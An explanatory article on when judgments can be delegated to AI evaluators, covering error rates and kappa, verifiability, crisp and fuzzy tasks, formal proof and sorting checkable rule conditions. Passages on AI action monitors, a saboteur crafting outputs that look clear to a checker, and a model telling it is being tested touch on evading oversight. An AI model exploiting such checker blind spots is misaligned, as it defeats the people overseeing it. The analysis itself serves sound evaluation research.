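# Criteria for deciding whether a judgment can be delegated to an AI evaluator

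## What it means to delegate a judgment to an AI evaluator

An AI evaluator, or judge, is a model that gives a verdict on the work or conduct of another system. It is usually a large language model (LLM), like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The judge receives the material to assess and written instructions, and returns a score, a pass or fail, or a preference between candidates. People delegate a judgment to it when they let its verdict take effect without a person deciding that case. For example, a teacher delegates grading if an AI's suggested marks go straight into the record, even if she could have checked them, but not if she reads each suggestion and then decides the mark herself.

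People began delegating judgments to AI evaluators because there were too few graders. *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025) describes two older options, human graders and automatic metrics. Human graders remain the standard for subjective qualities, but they are slow and expensive. Automatic metrics that count overlapping words are cheap, but they match human opinion poorly on open-ended tasks.

A verdict from an AI evaluator, or judge, depends on more than the model. *Dear Algo* (2026), a paper on a search and recommendation system, treats the judge as a measuring instrument made up of the model version, the prompt, the rubric (the written grading criteria), the scale, the decoding settings (which govern how the model picks its words) and the threshold for a pass. Evidence that the judge works applies only to the combination that was tested. For example, Surge AI uses Gemini 3.5 Flash to grade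 GDP.pdf, its set of 100 tasks on long professional documents. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests language models, runs the same tasks but prepares the documents differently and grades with GPT-5.6 Luna. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

### Verdicts and their uses in 2026

Benchmarks illustrate most of the forms a verdict can take. For HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 exam questions, Artificial Analysis has GPT-5.6 Luna compare each answer with a reference answer and mark it right or wrong. For GDP.pdf, the same model grades each of 1,275 criteria separately as pass or fail, and an attempt succeeds only if every criterion passes. In GDPval-AA, which covers work from 44 occupations, a judge drawn from a panel of three models ranks two unlabeled submissions for the same task, and these rankings are combined into Elo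 ratings, as in chess. Numerical scores suit work that deserves partial credit, such as the student solutions in *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of judges that grade mathematics. Some tests need no AI judge. An attempt at Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of programming and system tasks, passes only if it clears the task's own test suite.

Ranking two outputs is a different task from giving a yes-or-no verdict on one. A ranking picks the better of two letters even when both are illegal. The guide *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)* gives faithfulness as a case where comparison is unsuitable, since a summary either sticks to its source or doesn't. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) separates preference decisions from correctness decisions when it measures judges. Delegating a yes-or-no decision therefore requires evidence about the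 evaluator's yes-or-no verdicts.

Developers also train models on AI verdicts. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, an evaluator picks the less harmful of two responses, and developers then train the model to give more responses like it.

Monitoring works at a much larger scale. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports figures from Anthropic on its AI agents, models that carry out multi-step work with little supervision. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on the company's busiest internal platform. An automated monitor screened every action before it ran, making more than a billion decisions that month, and blocked about one in 47,000, or some 21,000 actions.

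In the same disclosure, a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic (September 2026) puts the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" at 26% and notes that it used its own models to make the ratings. AI judges are also used in medicine. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 134 studies and concluded that the judges complement expert evaluation and do not replace it.

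### Who decides: three arrangements

In the most cautious arrangement, the model advises and a person decides. The Los Angeles County trial court sends staff as many as 30,000 requests a year for default judgments (rulings against people who never responded to the suit) in debt cases. Staff spend about four minutes on each request, verifying more than a dozen legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool that helps them but leaves every decision to a person. Assisted users were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than unassisted ones.

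An AI evaluator that is meant only to advise can end up making the decision. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of LLM-based hiring systems, points out that a screening model influences which applications get attention and how candidates come across before any recruiter reads them. If a recruiter opens only the top 50 of 1,000 applications, the model has in effect rejected the other 950 applicants, even though the recruiter has formal authority over all the applications.

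Under a second arrangement, the model decides and a person reviews some cases, either because the system declines to decide them and escalates them or because people spot-check a sample of verdicts. Anthropic's other monitor reads agents' transcripts after the fact. Mint reports that it flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious reach a human. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes a similar monitoring product for Anthropic's business customers, in which automated systems flag suspicious patterns across many interactions and the customer's security team then investigates. It is easy to overlook that a monitor's finding of nothing wrong also takes effect, and that no person will see the transcript unless someone also samples the cleared ones.

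Finally, the model may decide alone. When an agent's action is blocked within seconds of the attempt, a reviewer has no time to step in. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, describes agents in finance, healthcare and law that must satisfy every condition of every applicable rule on every action, at a rate no reviewer can audit. Delegation, as defined above, starts with the second arrangement and is complete in the third. Some scales are finer, including the six-level one behind Anthropic's 26% figure, but three arrangements are enough to establish who decided a given case.

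### Three running cases

Three invented cases will carry the worked examples from here on.

**ANSWER KEY.** Every night a judge compares 20,000 short mathematics answers with reference answers and marks each one right or wrong. Artificial Analysis does something similar with HLE-Diamond. Most of the difficulty is in recognizing equivalent answers, such as "0.5" and "one half".

**DISCLOSURE.** A bank's AI agent writes 10,000 letters a month to customers. Each letter must adequately disclose any material conflict of interest, such as the bank's commission on a fund it recommends, within three business days. A judge checks the letters. The case adapts an example from Rhodes, who notes that checking the deadline is arithmetic on two dates, while deciding whether a conflict is material requires judgment. Deciding whether the disclosure is adequate also requires judgment.

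**RELEASE.** A developer has built a new model and must decide whether the evidence shows that it is safe enough to release. The evidence consists of test results, staff surveys and written argument, and the decision comes up a few times a year. Informed people disagree about real decisions of this kind. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the case Anthropic made about the risks of AI-driven research in a February 2026 report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Its objections included the sample size and framing of a staff survey.

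### Counting wrong verdicts

A judge that accepts or rejects work can pass work that should fail or reject work that should pass. How often each error occurs depends on the judge and on the base rate, the share of cases that are bad. The base rate is high in the Los Angeles debt cases, where 32% contained errors that should have led to an amended petition. Anthropic's figure of one blocked action in 47,000 includes any actions the monitor blocked wrongly and leaves out bad actions it let through, so it is not a base rate.

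Suppose that, for DISCLOSURE, compliance officers re-read 1,000 of the letters after the judge has ruled on them. Assume for now that the officers are always right. The counts are invented.

| | Letter adequate | Letter deficient | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 930 | 30 (wrong passes) | 960 |
| Judge rejects | 20 (wrong rejections) | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The judge and the officers agree on 950 of 1,000 letters (95%), but passing every letter unread would produce the same agreement rate. The two error rates are more informative. The judge wrongly rejected 20 of the 950 adequate letters (about 2%) and wrongly passed 30 of the 50 deficient ones (60%). At that rate, 300 deficient letters would go out in a full month of 10,000 letters.

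Cohen's kappa is the usual way to correct an agreement rate for luck. Its formula is

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where *P_o* is the observed agreement and *P_e* is the agreement to expect if both sides kept their overall pass rates but handed out passes at random. Here *P_o* is 0.95. Both sides would pass the same letter by chance with probability 0.96 × 0.95 = 0.912 and reject the same letter with probability 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.002, so *P_e* is 0.914. Kappa is then 0.036 / 0.086, or about 0.42, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The rubber stamp gets exactly 0. By the conventional bands in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), 0.42 counts as "moderate" agreement, which is a generous word for a judge that misses three deficient letters in five.

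When nearly all cases fall into one category, kappa can be near or below zero even if raters usually agree. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal texts, reports one quality on which two sets of ratings matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point, but kappa was −0.11. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which examines rule-breaking by coding agents, the judge Gemini-3-Flash had a kappa of 0.85 against human annotators on one kind of violation and −0.01 and −0.02 on two others. The paper attributes such negative scores largely to the rarity of those violations. For the same reason, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside kappa.

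The explanation is arithmetically correct, but it can reassure too much. Suppose only 5 letters in 1,000 are deficient, and the judge rejects 5 letters, all of them the wrong ones. Agreement is 99%, kappa is slightly below zero, and the judge has caught none of the deficient letters. With two labels and only a handful of disagreements, a negative kappa nearly always means that the judge and the people rejected none of the same cases. This is clear from the four counts in the table, but not from either summary figure. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) stresses that a judge's catch rate may also vary from one kind of case to another. Even the four counts can hide this variation, such as when a judge catches every undisclosed commission but misses every family tie.

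False alarms can also outnumber correct flags when the problem is rare. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a system in which Claude assesses each of its own conversations after responding. It reportedly catches 94% of high-priority cases, with a false-positive rate of 1%. If that rate means 1% of harmless conversations are flagged, and if, for illustration, one conversation in a thousand is harmful, then a million conversations would yield 940 correct flags and 9,990 mistaken ones, so only about one flag in twelve would be correct.

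### Why agreement with people is not the same as being right

The worked table depends on the assumption that the compliance officers are never wrong. Without that assumption, the same counts measure how closely the judge reproduces the officers' decisions, including their mistakes.

Some acceptance tests explicitly treat the AI judge as a substitute for a human grader. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, collected four human reviews for each of 45 solutions and tested whether the AI judge differed from the human graders about as much as they differed from one another. This is a sensible test of whether the judge can replace one of the graders, but it cannot expose a mistake that all the graders share. On such a mistake, a judge that copied the graders would score better than one that got the answer right.

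Agreement can even rise while correctness stands still. Rhodes recalls that psychiatry wrote more specific diagnostic criteria and gained agreement among clinicians without gaining validity. His own experiment with four language models went the same way. He asked them which conditions in regulatory text a fixed check could settle. When he gave them a far more detailed rubric, kappa between the models rose from a range of 0.20–0.50 to 0.55–0.69, and the extra agreement did not track the correct labels. (A language model had assigned those labels as well, so the result carries some uncertainty of its own.)

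The reference that an evaluator is scored against therefore needs as much scrutiny as the score. Anthropic's self-assessment figures use a heavier classifier as the reference. Across all priority levels, Claude Fable 5 finds 78% of the conversations that the classifier flags. Harmful conversations that both systems miss don't lower that figure or the 94%. In *LLJ Cards*, a set of guidelines for using LLM judges, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) make the general point that agreement with a chosen reference is only one aspect of validity, and they ask users to consider what harm incorrect results could do.

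This matters more in some of the running cases than in others. In ANSWER KEY, agreement with the key is nearly the same as correctness, provided the key is right. In DISCLOSURE, agreement and correctness coincide for the deadline but can differ on what is material. In RELEASE, it isn't clear whom the judge should agree with, since a judge that endorsed Anthropic's February report would have contradicted METR's reviewers.

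Four criteria matter when deciding whether to delegate a judgment to an AI evaluator. Verifiability is how easily and reliably a given checker can establish whether an answer is correct. Stakes are the harm that follows when someone acts on a wrong verdict, and reversibility is how fully and easily people can undo that harm. Adversarial pressure is any process that favors outputs that pass the evaluator, whether or not they are good. The fourth criterion is whether people can check enough verdicts, and check them well enough, to learn how often the evaluator is wrong.

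## Verifiability: whether the answer can be checked

Whether an answer can be checked depends partly on how much time the checker has. Suppose a compliance officer needs six minutes to check one DISCLOSURE letter properly. Checking the month's 10,000 letters would take 1,000 hours, or about six people's work. If the bank gives the whole job to one officer, she has just under a minute per letter, which is enough to see that it contains a disclosure paragraph but not to find out whether the paragraph covers every commission.

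Verifiability is therefore a relation between an answer, a checker and a budget. More exactly, a checker C can verify answers of a given kind, spending at most a budget B on each, if

$$P(\text{C passes} \mid \text{answer wrong}) \le \alpha \quad \text{and} \quad P(\text{C rejects} \mid \text{answer right}) \le \beta$$

where α and β are the highest rates of wrong passes and wrong rejections that the user will accept. A rubber stamp would meet the second limit and fail the first.

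*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also includes a budget in its definition. Its verifier decides whether a claimed error in an answer is real, and can return "upheld", "rejected" or "unresolved". The "unresolved" verdict is worth copying because a check that runs out of time provides little information about the answer. If the only options are pass and fail, someone has to decide in advance which one to use when the result is unknown.

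Economists use "verifiable" in a related sense. According to *What Info Is Verifiable?*, you can buy insurance against rain in your city tomorrow but not against feeling discouraged, because only the rain is verifiable. You know whether you feel discouraged, but a court can't establish it.

The same piece of work can also be easy to check for one property and hard to check for another. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), AI researcher Jason Wei notes that engineers need years to write the code for a website like Instagram, but any layperson can quickly tell whether the site works. She can see whether the photos load, but she has no way of telling whether a stranger could read her private messages.

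### Four parts that can come apart

Four things determine whether a checker can stay within the error limits: whether the question has a correct answer, how much time or money one check takes, how noisy the check is, and whether the checker has a reference answer or a test. An answer can be easy to check in one of these respects and hard in another.

A sum is right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of it. Expert agreement is evidence that such an answer is right but doesn't make it right. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that 19th-century physicists widely accepted the aether, a supposed medium for light waves that turned out not to exist.

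Cost can rule out a check even when the fact is plain. Wei's example is a new diet of nothing but bison and broccoli. Anyone can propose it in a second, and finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years. (Some checks are also dangerous to run, which is a matter of stakes.)

A quick check may be unreliable. A test suite runs in seconds, but if it covers only half of what a program does, a program broken in the other half will pass. Running the suite again won't help, because the same tests will miss the same bug.

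Whether an answer can be checked often depends most on whether the checker has a reference answer. *Rethinking Verifiability*, an essay on training AI models, calls an answer key "privileged information" because a checker can't work it out from the problem and the proposed answer alone. Checking the final answer to a competition problem is trivial with the key, but without it, checking is almost as hard as solving the problem. Written working or a critique can be generated from the problem and the proposed answer, so in principle it adds no information about whether the answer is right, but it can save the checker a great deal of computation. For example, nobody knows a fast general way to confirm on an ordinary computer that a 600-digit number is the product of exactly two primes. If whoever made the number also provides the two primes, a laptop can confirm it almost at once.

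Wei points out that preparing a reference in advance makes every later check less work. In ANSWER KEY, suppose the 20,000 nightly answers come from 400 students answering the same 50 questions, and a teacher needs ten minutes to write each reference answer. Writing the key takes her about eight hours, or 1.5 seconds per student answer.

Wei lists five conditions that make a task verifiable:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees what good solutions are.
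2. Fast to verify: a check takes a few seconds.
3. Scalable to verify: many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. Low noise: the result of the check tracks the quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem.

He wrote the list to predict which tasks developers can train AI to do. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Some of the conditions are too strict as criteria for delegating a judgment. RELEASE comes up a few times a year, so a check could take days and still be practical, and a pass-or-fail decision on a letter doesn't need a ranking. The first condition is too loose because everyone can agree and be wrong, as they were about the aether.

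If the law is right, models will tend to be most capable on tasks that people could already check easily, and for many of those tasks a test suite or an answer key would work in place of an AI evaluator. People most want a capable judge for tasks without such a check, but those are the tasks for which developers have had the least training material.

### Crisp, fuzzy and hard to supervise

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute place tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, which they take from the AI alignment researcher Jan Leike. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the correct answers. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether an output is good. Some fuzzy tasks are also hard to supervise, meaning that people make systematic errors when judging whether an output is correct.

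Whether a task is crisp or fuzzy is separate from how difficult it is. Finding the two prime factors of a 600-digit number is crisp, but nobody can do it in a reasonable time. Deciding whether a picture contains a bus is fuzzy, since no one can write down exactly which arrangements of pixels count as a bus, but people are seldom wrong about it. Bowkis and colleagues put writing in the same group as recognizing a bus, because it's hard to say precisely what makes a text good, yet readers' reactions are reliable enough to train a model on.

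"Systematically" is the important word in the definition of "hard to supervise", because a majority vote can correct independent mistakes but not shared ones. If five reviewers each judge 80% of cases correctly and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right about 94% of the time. If all five are wrong about the same 20% of cases, the vote is right 80% of the time, and adding fifty reviewers with the same blind spot would not improve it.

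Most real jobs mix crisp and fuzzy questions. Bowkis and colleagues describe automated red teaming, in which an AI agent searches for ways to make another model misbehave. The agent has to make fuzzy decisions about which behaviors to look for, how to build the test environment and how to interpret what happened, even though the work looks crisp. DISCLOSURE combines a largely fuzzy question about whether a letter is adequate with a crisp one about whether it went out on time. Separating the crisp parts of a job from the fuzzy ones is useful, but whether a model can be trusted to do this is a separate question.

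Evidence about AI ability comes disproportionately from crisp tasks, whose answers are easy to check. *benchmarking real work* argues that test designers favor these tasks and that this pushes estimates of ability upward. Grading a fuzzy task well is expensive. One method is to ask a software project's maintainers whether they would accept an AI-written change. The essay also reports anecdotally that models seem to do worse on manually graded tasks. Anyone delegating a fuzzy judgment should therefore discount a high score on a crisp benchmark.

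### Is checking easier than producing?

The case for delegating checks early rests on the general principle that evaluation is easier than generation, which Leike put forward in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023). Spectators can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in, and shoppers can choose a smartphone they couldn't build. A programmer who would never have found a bug can confirm it once someone points to the line. Leike also claimed that the principle holds for academic research, including alignment research, so people could have AI do such research and evaluate the results.

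Applied to AI evaluators, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. For most work worth delegating, checking a proposed answer is easier than producing a good one.
2. The same is true of models, so a model can check some kinds of work that it couldn't reliably produce.
3. A checker that can't follow an answer can send it back and ask for a clearer one, so it never has to settle the hardest cases.
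4. Therefore people can delegate the checking of a kind of work before they can trust a model to produce that work unchecked.

The second premise has some experimental support, though less than it first appears. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), GPT-4o, now an old model, either solved 181 mathematics problems itself or checked solutions from a much smaller model. Accuracy was the same, but GPT-4o used 193 tokens (chunks of text) per problem when checking and 483 when solving. The result leaves open whether checking was more reliable than solving.

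*Hard2Verify* (2025) offers more direct evidence on reliability. Three models wrote solutions to very hard mathematics problems and then checked their own steps, while human annotators marked every step as right or wrong. On all but a few problems, the share of steps a model checked correctly was higher than the share it had written correctly. But this comparison favors checking, because a model that wrote 70% of its steps correctly and then approved them all unread would agree with the annotators on exactly 70% of the steps. A verification rate above the solve rate therefore shows only that the model did better than it would have by approving every step. Small error rates per step also add up. If a checker wrongly flags 2% of correct steps, independently of one another, it will flag at least one step in 64% of flawless 50-step proofs.

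Results of this kind don't necessarily transfer from one task to another. Recognizing correct dates, for example, doesn't show that a model can find the flaw in a proof. *The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes at least three phenomena that researchers call a "generation-verification gap". One, which is factual, is that people and models recognize a name on a list more easily than they recall it. Another, which is computational, is that for many problems, testing a candidate solution takes far fewer steps than finding one.

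#### Wentworth's objection and Christiano's reply

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, rejects the first premise. He argues that many people believe it because they are thinking of the problems computer scientists call NP, which are roughly those whose solutions are easy to check, such as a large Sudoku. Most experts believe that solutions to many of these problems are hard to find. But that implies only that checking is easier than producing *among problems where checking is easy*, which is a much less impressive claim.

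His counterexample is the task of writing a computer program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. This is easy, since a program that prints "hello" and ends is enough. But checking an answer is impossible in general, because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it halts.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth extends the point to everyday life. He writes that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, he would usually find it bad in some way he hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. Since buyers don't know what to look for, manufacturers have no reason to fix it. He expects delegated alignment research to go wrong in the same way, although he still gives it a real chance of success. A commenter on the essay replied that a buyer with an hour to spend doesn't need the best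 possible refrigerator, only one that improves her life. On the definition above, both can be right, because they are asking different questions about the refrigerator, with different budgets for answering them.

Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher named in the title, replied directly to the halting example. He accepts the first premise as a generalization from experience, with exceptions, but rejects the counterexample's assumption that the checker must be able to rule on every possible program. He compares the situation to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would require very precise instruments, but the customer can ask for a taller one. Similarly, someone who asks for a program that halts and receives a baffling one can send it back. His reply relies mainly on this point, which is the third premise.

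Many website owners already make users' posts easier to check by restricting their format. It's hard to confirm that arbitrary web code is harmless, so they accept only a format in which harmful code is easy to exclude. They reject anything else, which is most of what a user could write, without checking whether it is harmful.

#### When an opponent chooses the cases

Sending work back helps only if the checker notices that something is unclear. Wentworth replied to Christiano that an opponent would look for wrong answers that seem perfectly clear to the checker. The checker then has to be right about every input the opponent might choose, including inputs designed to exploit its weaknesses. This objection challenges the third premise and can succeed even where the first premise is true. For example, an honest colleague's code may be much easier to check than to write, but checking a saboteur's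 code is harder than writing your own.

Christiano agreed that attackers have an advantage, since they can concentrate on one spot while defenders have to cover them all. But he argued that when someone correctly points out a particular flaw, the claim is still easy to confirm, so one AI system can search for flaws and a person or a weaker model can confirm what it finds. He cited a contest for innocent-looking C programs with hidden malicious behavior, in which laypeople can quickly recognize the trick once someone shows it to them. Wentworth objected that people would mostly fail to notice the cases they couldn't recognize, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare. His objection is fair for casual experience, but it has less force where the truth comes out independently of anyone's judgment, for instance when someone breaks into the system.

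Marro and colleagues call a field "witness-admitting" if wrong answers have *witnesses*, meaning evidence, such as a counterexample or a failing test, that a checker can confirm by looking at a small part of the answer. A checker can often confirm that one step of a 50-page proof doesn't follow, even when checking the whole proof is infeasible. In their experiment, eight models wrote mathematics problems, answered one another's and disputed the answers. Replacing the human adjudicators with models, even one as weak as GPT-3.5, barely changed the ranking of the eight (the rank correlation with the human version was at least 0.98).

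The guarantee applies only when a checker confirms a witness, which shows that the answer is wrong. If nobody produces a witness, we know only that the critics who looked at the answer didn't produce one with the resources they had. An AI evaluator's rejections therefore deserve more trust than its passes when they come with a witness. A judge that rejects a DISCLOSURE letter can quote the commission that the letter omits, and an officer can confirm the omission in seconds. A judge that passes a letter has no comparable evidence to show, because it is claiming that nothing is missing. Christiano's reply is convincing for rejections that come with a witness, but Wentworth's objection still holds for passes wherever a person or process selects answers for their ability to get past the evaluator.

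### What a formal proof can settle

A formal proof is the obvious way to certify that nothing is wrong. Its author writes the claim and every step of the argument in a precise language such as Lean, and a program checks each step against fixed rules. Unless the program has a bug, a proof it accepts shows that the claim follows from its assumptions. The check doesn't depend on understanding the argument or trusting its author, so a deliberately misleading proof is no more likely to pass than an honest mistake. The objection about hostile inputs largely doesn't apply to claims that people can state in this form.

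However, many claims can't be stated in this form. Marro and colleagues call formal verification "powerful but domain-limited" because it doesn't cover tasks whose requirements are informal or incomplete. Nobody can prove that a letter discloses a conflict adequately until someone has defined "adequately" in terms a program can process. The problem arises even in software, as when a commenter on Wentworth's essay imagines outsourcing part of an app and asking for a proof that the code does what he wants and has no security holes. He says that stating what he wants in a formal language would take at least as much work as writing the code, and that a security expert would distrust the proof's assumptions. For example, a proof that a program never reads outside its own memory doesn't rule out the program printing passwords in a public log.

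The formal statement may also fail to express what its author meant. In *FormalAlign* (2024), experts in Lean judged whether 80 mathematical statements in ordinary language matched their Lean versions. They were right 79.58% of the time on average, and their agreement was 0.49 by Fleiss' kappa, a measure related to Cohen's kappa but suited to larger groups of raters. Each expert took about three hours, or a little over two minutes per pair, so more time might have improved the results. But mathematical statements are much closer to formal language than anything in a bank's rulebook, so formal versions of the bank's rules would probably be harder to check.

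The deadline in DISCLOSURE shows how this can happen. A program can do the date arithmetic correctly, but someone has to tell it which two dates to compare. If the programmer counts from when the agent writes the letter, but the deadline runs from when the agent recommends the fund, a letter written a month late and sent that same afternoon will pass. A valid proof that the program implements the programmer's version of the rule would not catch the mistake.

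With formal proof, people judge the specification instead of each answer. This helps when one specification covers many answers, because people can examine it slowly once and a program can check every answer against it. It helps little when every case needs a new specification.

### Where the three running cases fall

The table treats the two halves of DISCLOSURE separately, because they fall far apart on the scale.

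| | ANSWER KEY | DISCLOSURE: deadline | DISCLOSURE: materiality and adequacy | RELEASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact of the matter | Yes | Yes | In clear cases; disputed at the margin | Yes about future harm; disputed about whether the evidence suffices |
| Cost of one check | Seconds | A fraction of a second | Minutes of an officer's time | Days or weeks of expert time |
| Noise | Low, mainly from equivalent forms | Very low if the dates are the right ones | Substantial | Unknown |
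| Reference or test | Answer key | Calendar and records | None, unless officers label a sample | None before release |
| Type of task | Crisp | Crisp | Fuzzy, often easy to supervise | Fuzzy and hard to supervise |

ANSWER KEY is close to the ideal, and most of the remaining risk is in the key. If a reference answer is wrong, the judge will reject every correct answer to that question. One wrong entry among the 50 questions could affect up to 400 answers a night. A teacher will therefore prevent more errors by re-reading the key than by re-reading the same number of verdicts.

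An ordinary program can check the deadline, so that part barely needs an AI evaluator. The bank can also reduce how much of the remaining work needs judgment. It could require the agent to list every commission in a fixed table, then have a program compare the table with the bank's payment records to check whether the letter omits a recorded commission. Judgment would still be needed to identify conflicts that leave no payment record, such as an adviser whose sister manages the fund, and to decide whether the wording would mislead an ordinary customer.

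In RELEASE, the most important fact is how the model will behave after release, which the developer's staff can only infer beforehand from substitutes such as test results. Bowkis and colleagues count that inference among the tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed. A longer deadline or a larger panel would reduce noise but wouldn't remove an error that the reviewers share. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, distinguishes "output-focused" verification, which examines the thing itself, from "process-focused" verification, which examines how it came about. For RELEASE, a process-focused reviewer could ask who chose the tests, whether the model could tell that it was being tested, and which results would have stopped the release. The developer's records contain crisp answers to some of those questions, but whether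 good answers mean that the model is safe is still a fuzzy question.

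## Who decides which criteria are checkable

Someone has to decide which conditions of a rule a program can settle and which need a judge, and that decision itself takes judgment. In DISCLOSURE, a program can check "within three business days" with arithmetic, but a judge has to decide what is "material". Many conditions are harder to classify. For example, a program can check "the letter names every commission the bank receives" against the payment records, but only if the records are complete and someone has settled whether a fee paid to the bank's parent company counts as a commission.

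This sorting comes before any escalation. A typical escalation scheme passes a case to a person when the judge seems unsure. If the bank has assigned "material" to a program, no judge considers that condition, so there is no uncertainty about it to trigger escalation. Rhodes argues that every escalation scheme depends on this earlier step, and that nobody had measured how reliable it is. Random spot checks are less vulnerable to sorting mistakes, because an officer who rereads a whole letter can notice a missing conflict whatever the program concluded.

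### Over-claiming and under-claiming

Over-claiming checkability means treating a condition as checkable when it needs judgment, and under-claiming means sending one to a judge when a program could check it.

Suppose the bank over-claims by having a program pass any letter that contains the word "commission". At the 5% rate assumed earlier, 500 of the month's 10,000 letters are deficient. If all 500 contain the word, they all pass, compared with 300 under the judge in the earlier example, and nothing unusual appears in the program's log. If the bank instead under-claims by having a judge check the deadline, it pays for 10,000 model calls a month to compare pairs of dates, but it can see this waste on its bill.

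Rhodes therefore says that over-claiming goes unnoticed, while under-claiming gets noticed. This is true of DISCLOSURE, where over-claiming produces wrong passes, but less true of ANSWER KEY. A program that compares answers character by character will reject "one half" when the key has "0.5", and students will reveal the error by complaining.

Sorting errors also accumulate. If a rule has ten conditions, each with an independent 95% chance of being sorted correctly, all ten are sorted correctly only about 60% of the time.

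### Rules and standards

Lawyers have long made a similar distinction between rules and standards. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) defines the difference by when the content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while whoever applies a standard decides what it required afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving unreasonably fast is a standard. Rules take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so rules make most sense where the same question comes up often.

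With 10,000 letters a month, the bank has a good reason to replace "material" with a rule such as "any commission above $50". The bank would use judgment once, to choose $50, and a program could then check the letters. But the rule would catch a $51 commission on a million-dollar investment and miss an adviser whose sister manages the fund. The bank also may not be free to replace the word, because if a regulator wrote "material", the bank has to comply with what the regulator meant.

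Even a plain rule leaves more to interpretation than it seems to. Robohub reports an experiment, *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, in which Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of speed limits. According to the Uehiro Centre, an ethics institute at Oxford, the programmers worked separately, using sensor readings of speed from an hour-long commute. According to a passage that Slashdot quotes, they had to decide whether each reading above the limit was a separate offense or a run of consecutive readings was a single one. If a sensor takes a reading every second, a program that correctly counts the offenses in ten minutes of continuous speeding issues 600 tickets under the first interpretation and one under the second.

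### How designers sort criteria

People who build evaluations usually decide in advance which criteria are checkable. Zhou and Shbita (2026), in *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models*, recommend fixed checks for properties such as formatting and a model judge for subjective ones. For diagrams that a model writes in code, a parser can check whether the code is valid, which leaves the judge to assess the logic. *An Agentic Evaluation Framework for AI-Generated Scientific Code in PETSc* (2026) makes a similar division, with six of its eight quality evaluators relying on a model and two using fixed checks. Its designers had not yet compared the model's quality scores with independent expert review.

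A designer can also correctly identify which criteria are checkable and then keep only those. IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, uses only criteria that a program can check, such as length and required keywords. Zhou and Shbita used it to test a "model" that always outputs a fixed string such as "AAA". This scored 17.55, close to the 19.72 of GPT-2, an early language model.

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine industry practitioners choose between code and a model for each criterion. The participants seemed sure of their choices and preferred code for formats, counts and required phrases. One participant picked the model whenever they couldn't immediately think of a suitable program, so the choice depended on the participant's programming knowledge as well as on the criterion.

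Participants' confidence didn't guarantee that the code checked what they meant. All nine wanted to exclude hashtags from a list of names taken from tweets, and two got the same program, which looked for the "#" character. This worked for the participant who wanted "Nike" without the symbol, but not for the one who wanted to leave out anything that had appeared as a hashtag. Some participants also changed their criteria as they graded. Two first required every item on the list to be a proper noun, then wanted to require this of only most items. Someone who decides whether a criterion is checkable before seeing any outputs may therefore be judging a different criterion from the one they end up with.

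*Codifying the Judge* (2026) sorts individual cases instead of criteria. Several programs vote on each case, and a model judge takes over when the votes give too little confidence. This gave nearly the same trade-off as a separate model trained with the correct answers to choose between the programs and the judge. But programs that make the same mistake will agree. If every program in DISCLOSURE looks for the word "commission", the votes will be unanimous and the letter will never go to the judge.

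### When models do the sorting

Rhodes tested whether models can take over the designer's job of deciding which conditions are checkable. He used 832 conditions from six sources: 120 formatting instructions from IFEval, which are clearly checkable; 80 open-ended questions from the benchmark MT-Bench, which clearly need judgment; 175 conditions from the EU AI Act; 56 from FINRA, which regulates US brokers; 73 from the rules of a working credit agent; and 328 synthetic ones. He asked four models (Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B) to label each condition as checkable if a fixed procedure could get the exact answer from stated facts without interpretation, and as needing judgment otherwise. They could not answer "unsure". He collected about 22,000 labels across variations in the instructions and wording.

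On the clear cases, kappa between pairs of models was 0.92 to 0.99. On the 231 regulatory conditions, it fell to 0.20 to 0.50, and all four models agreed on only 39% of them.

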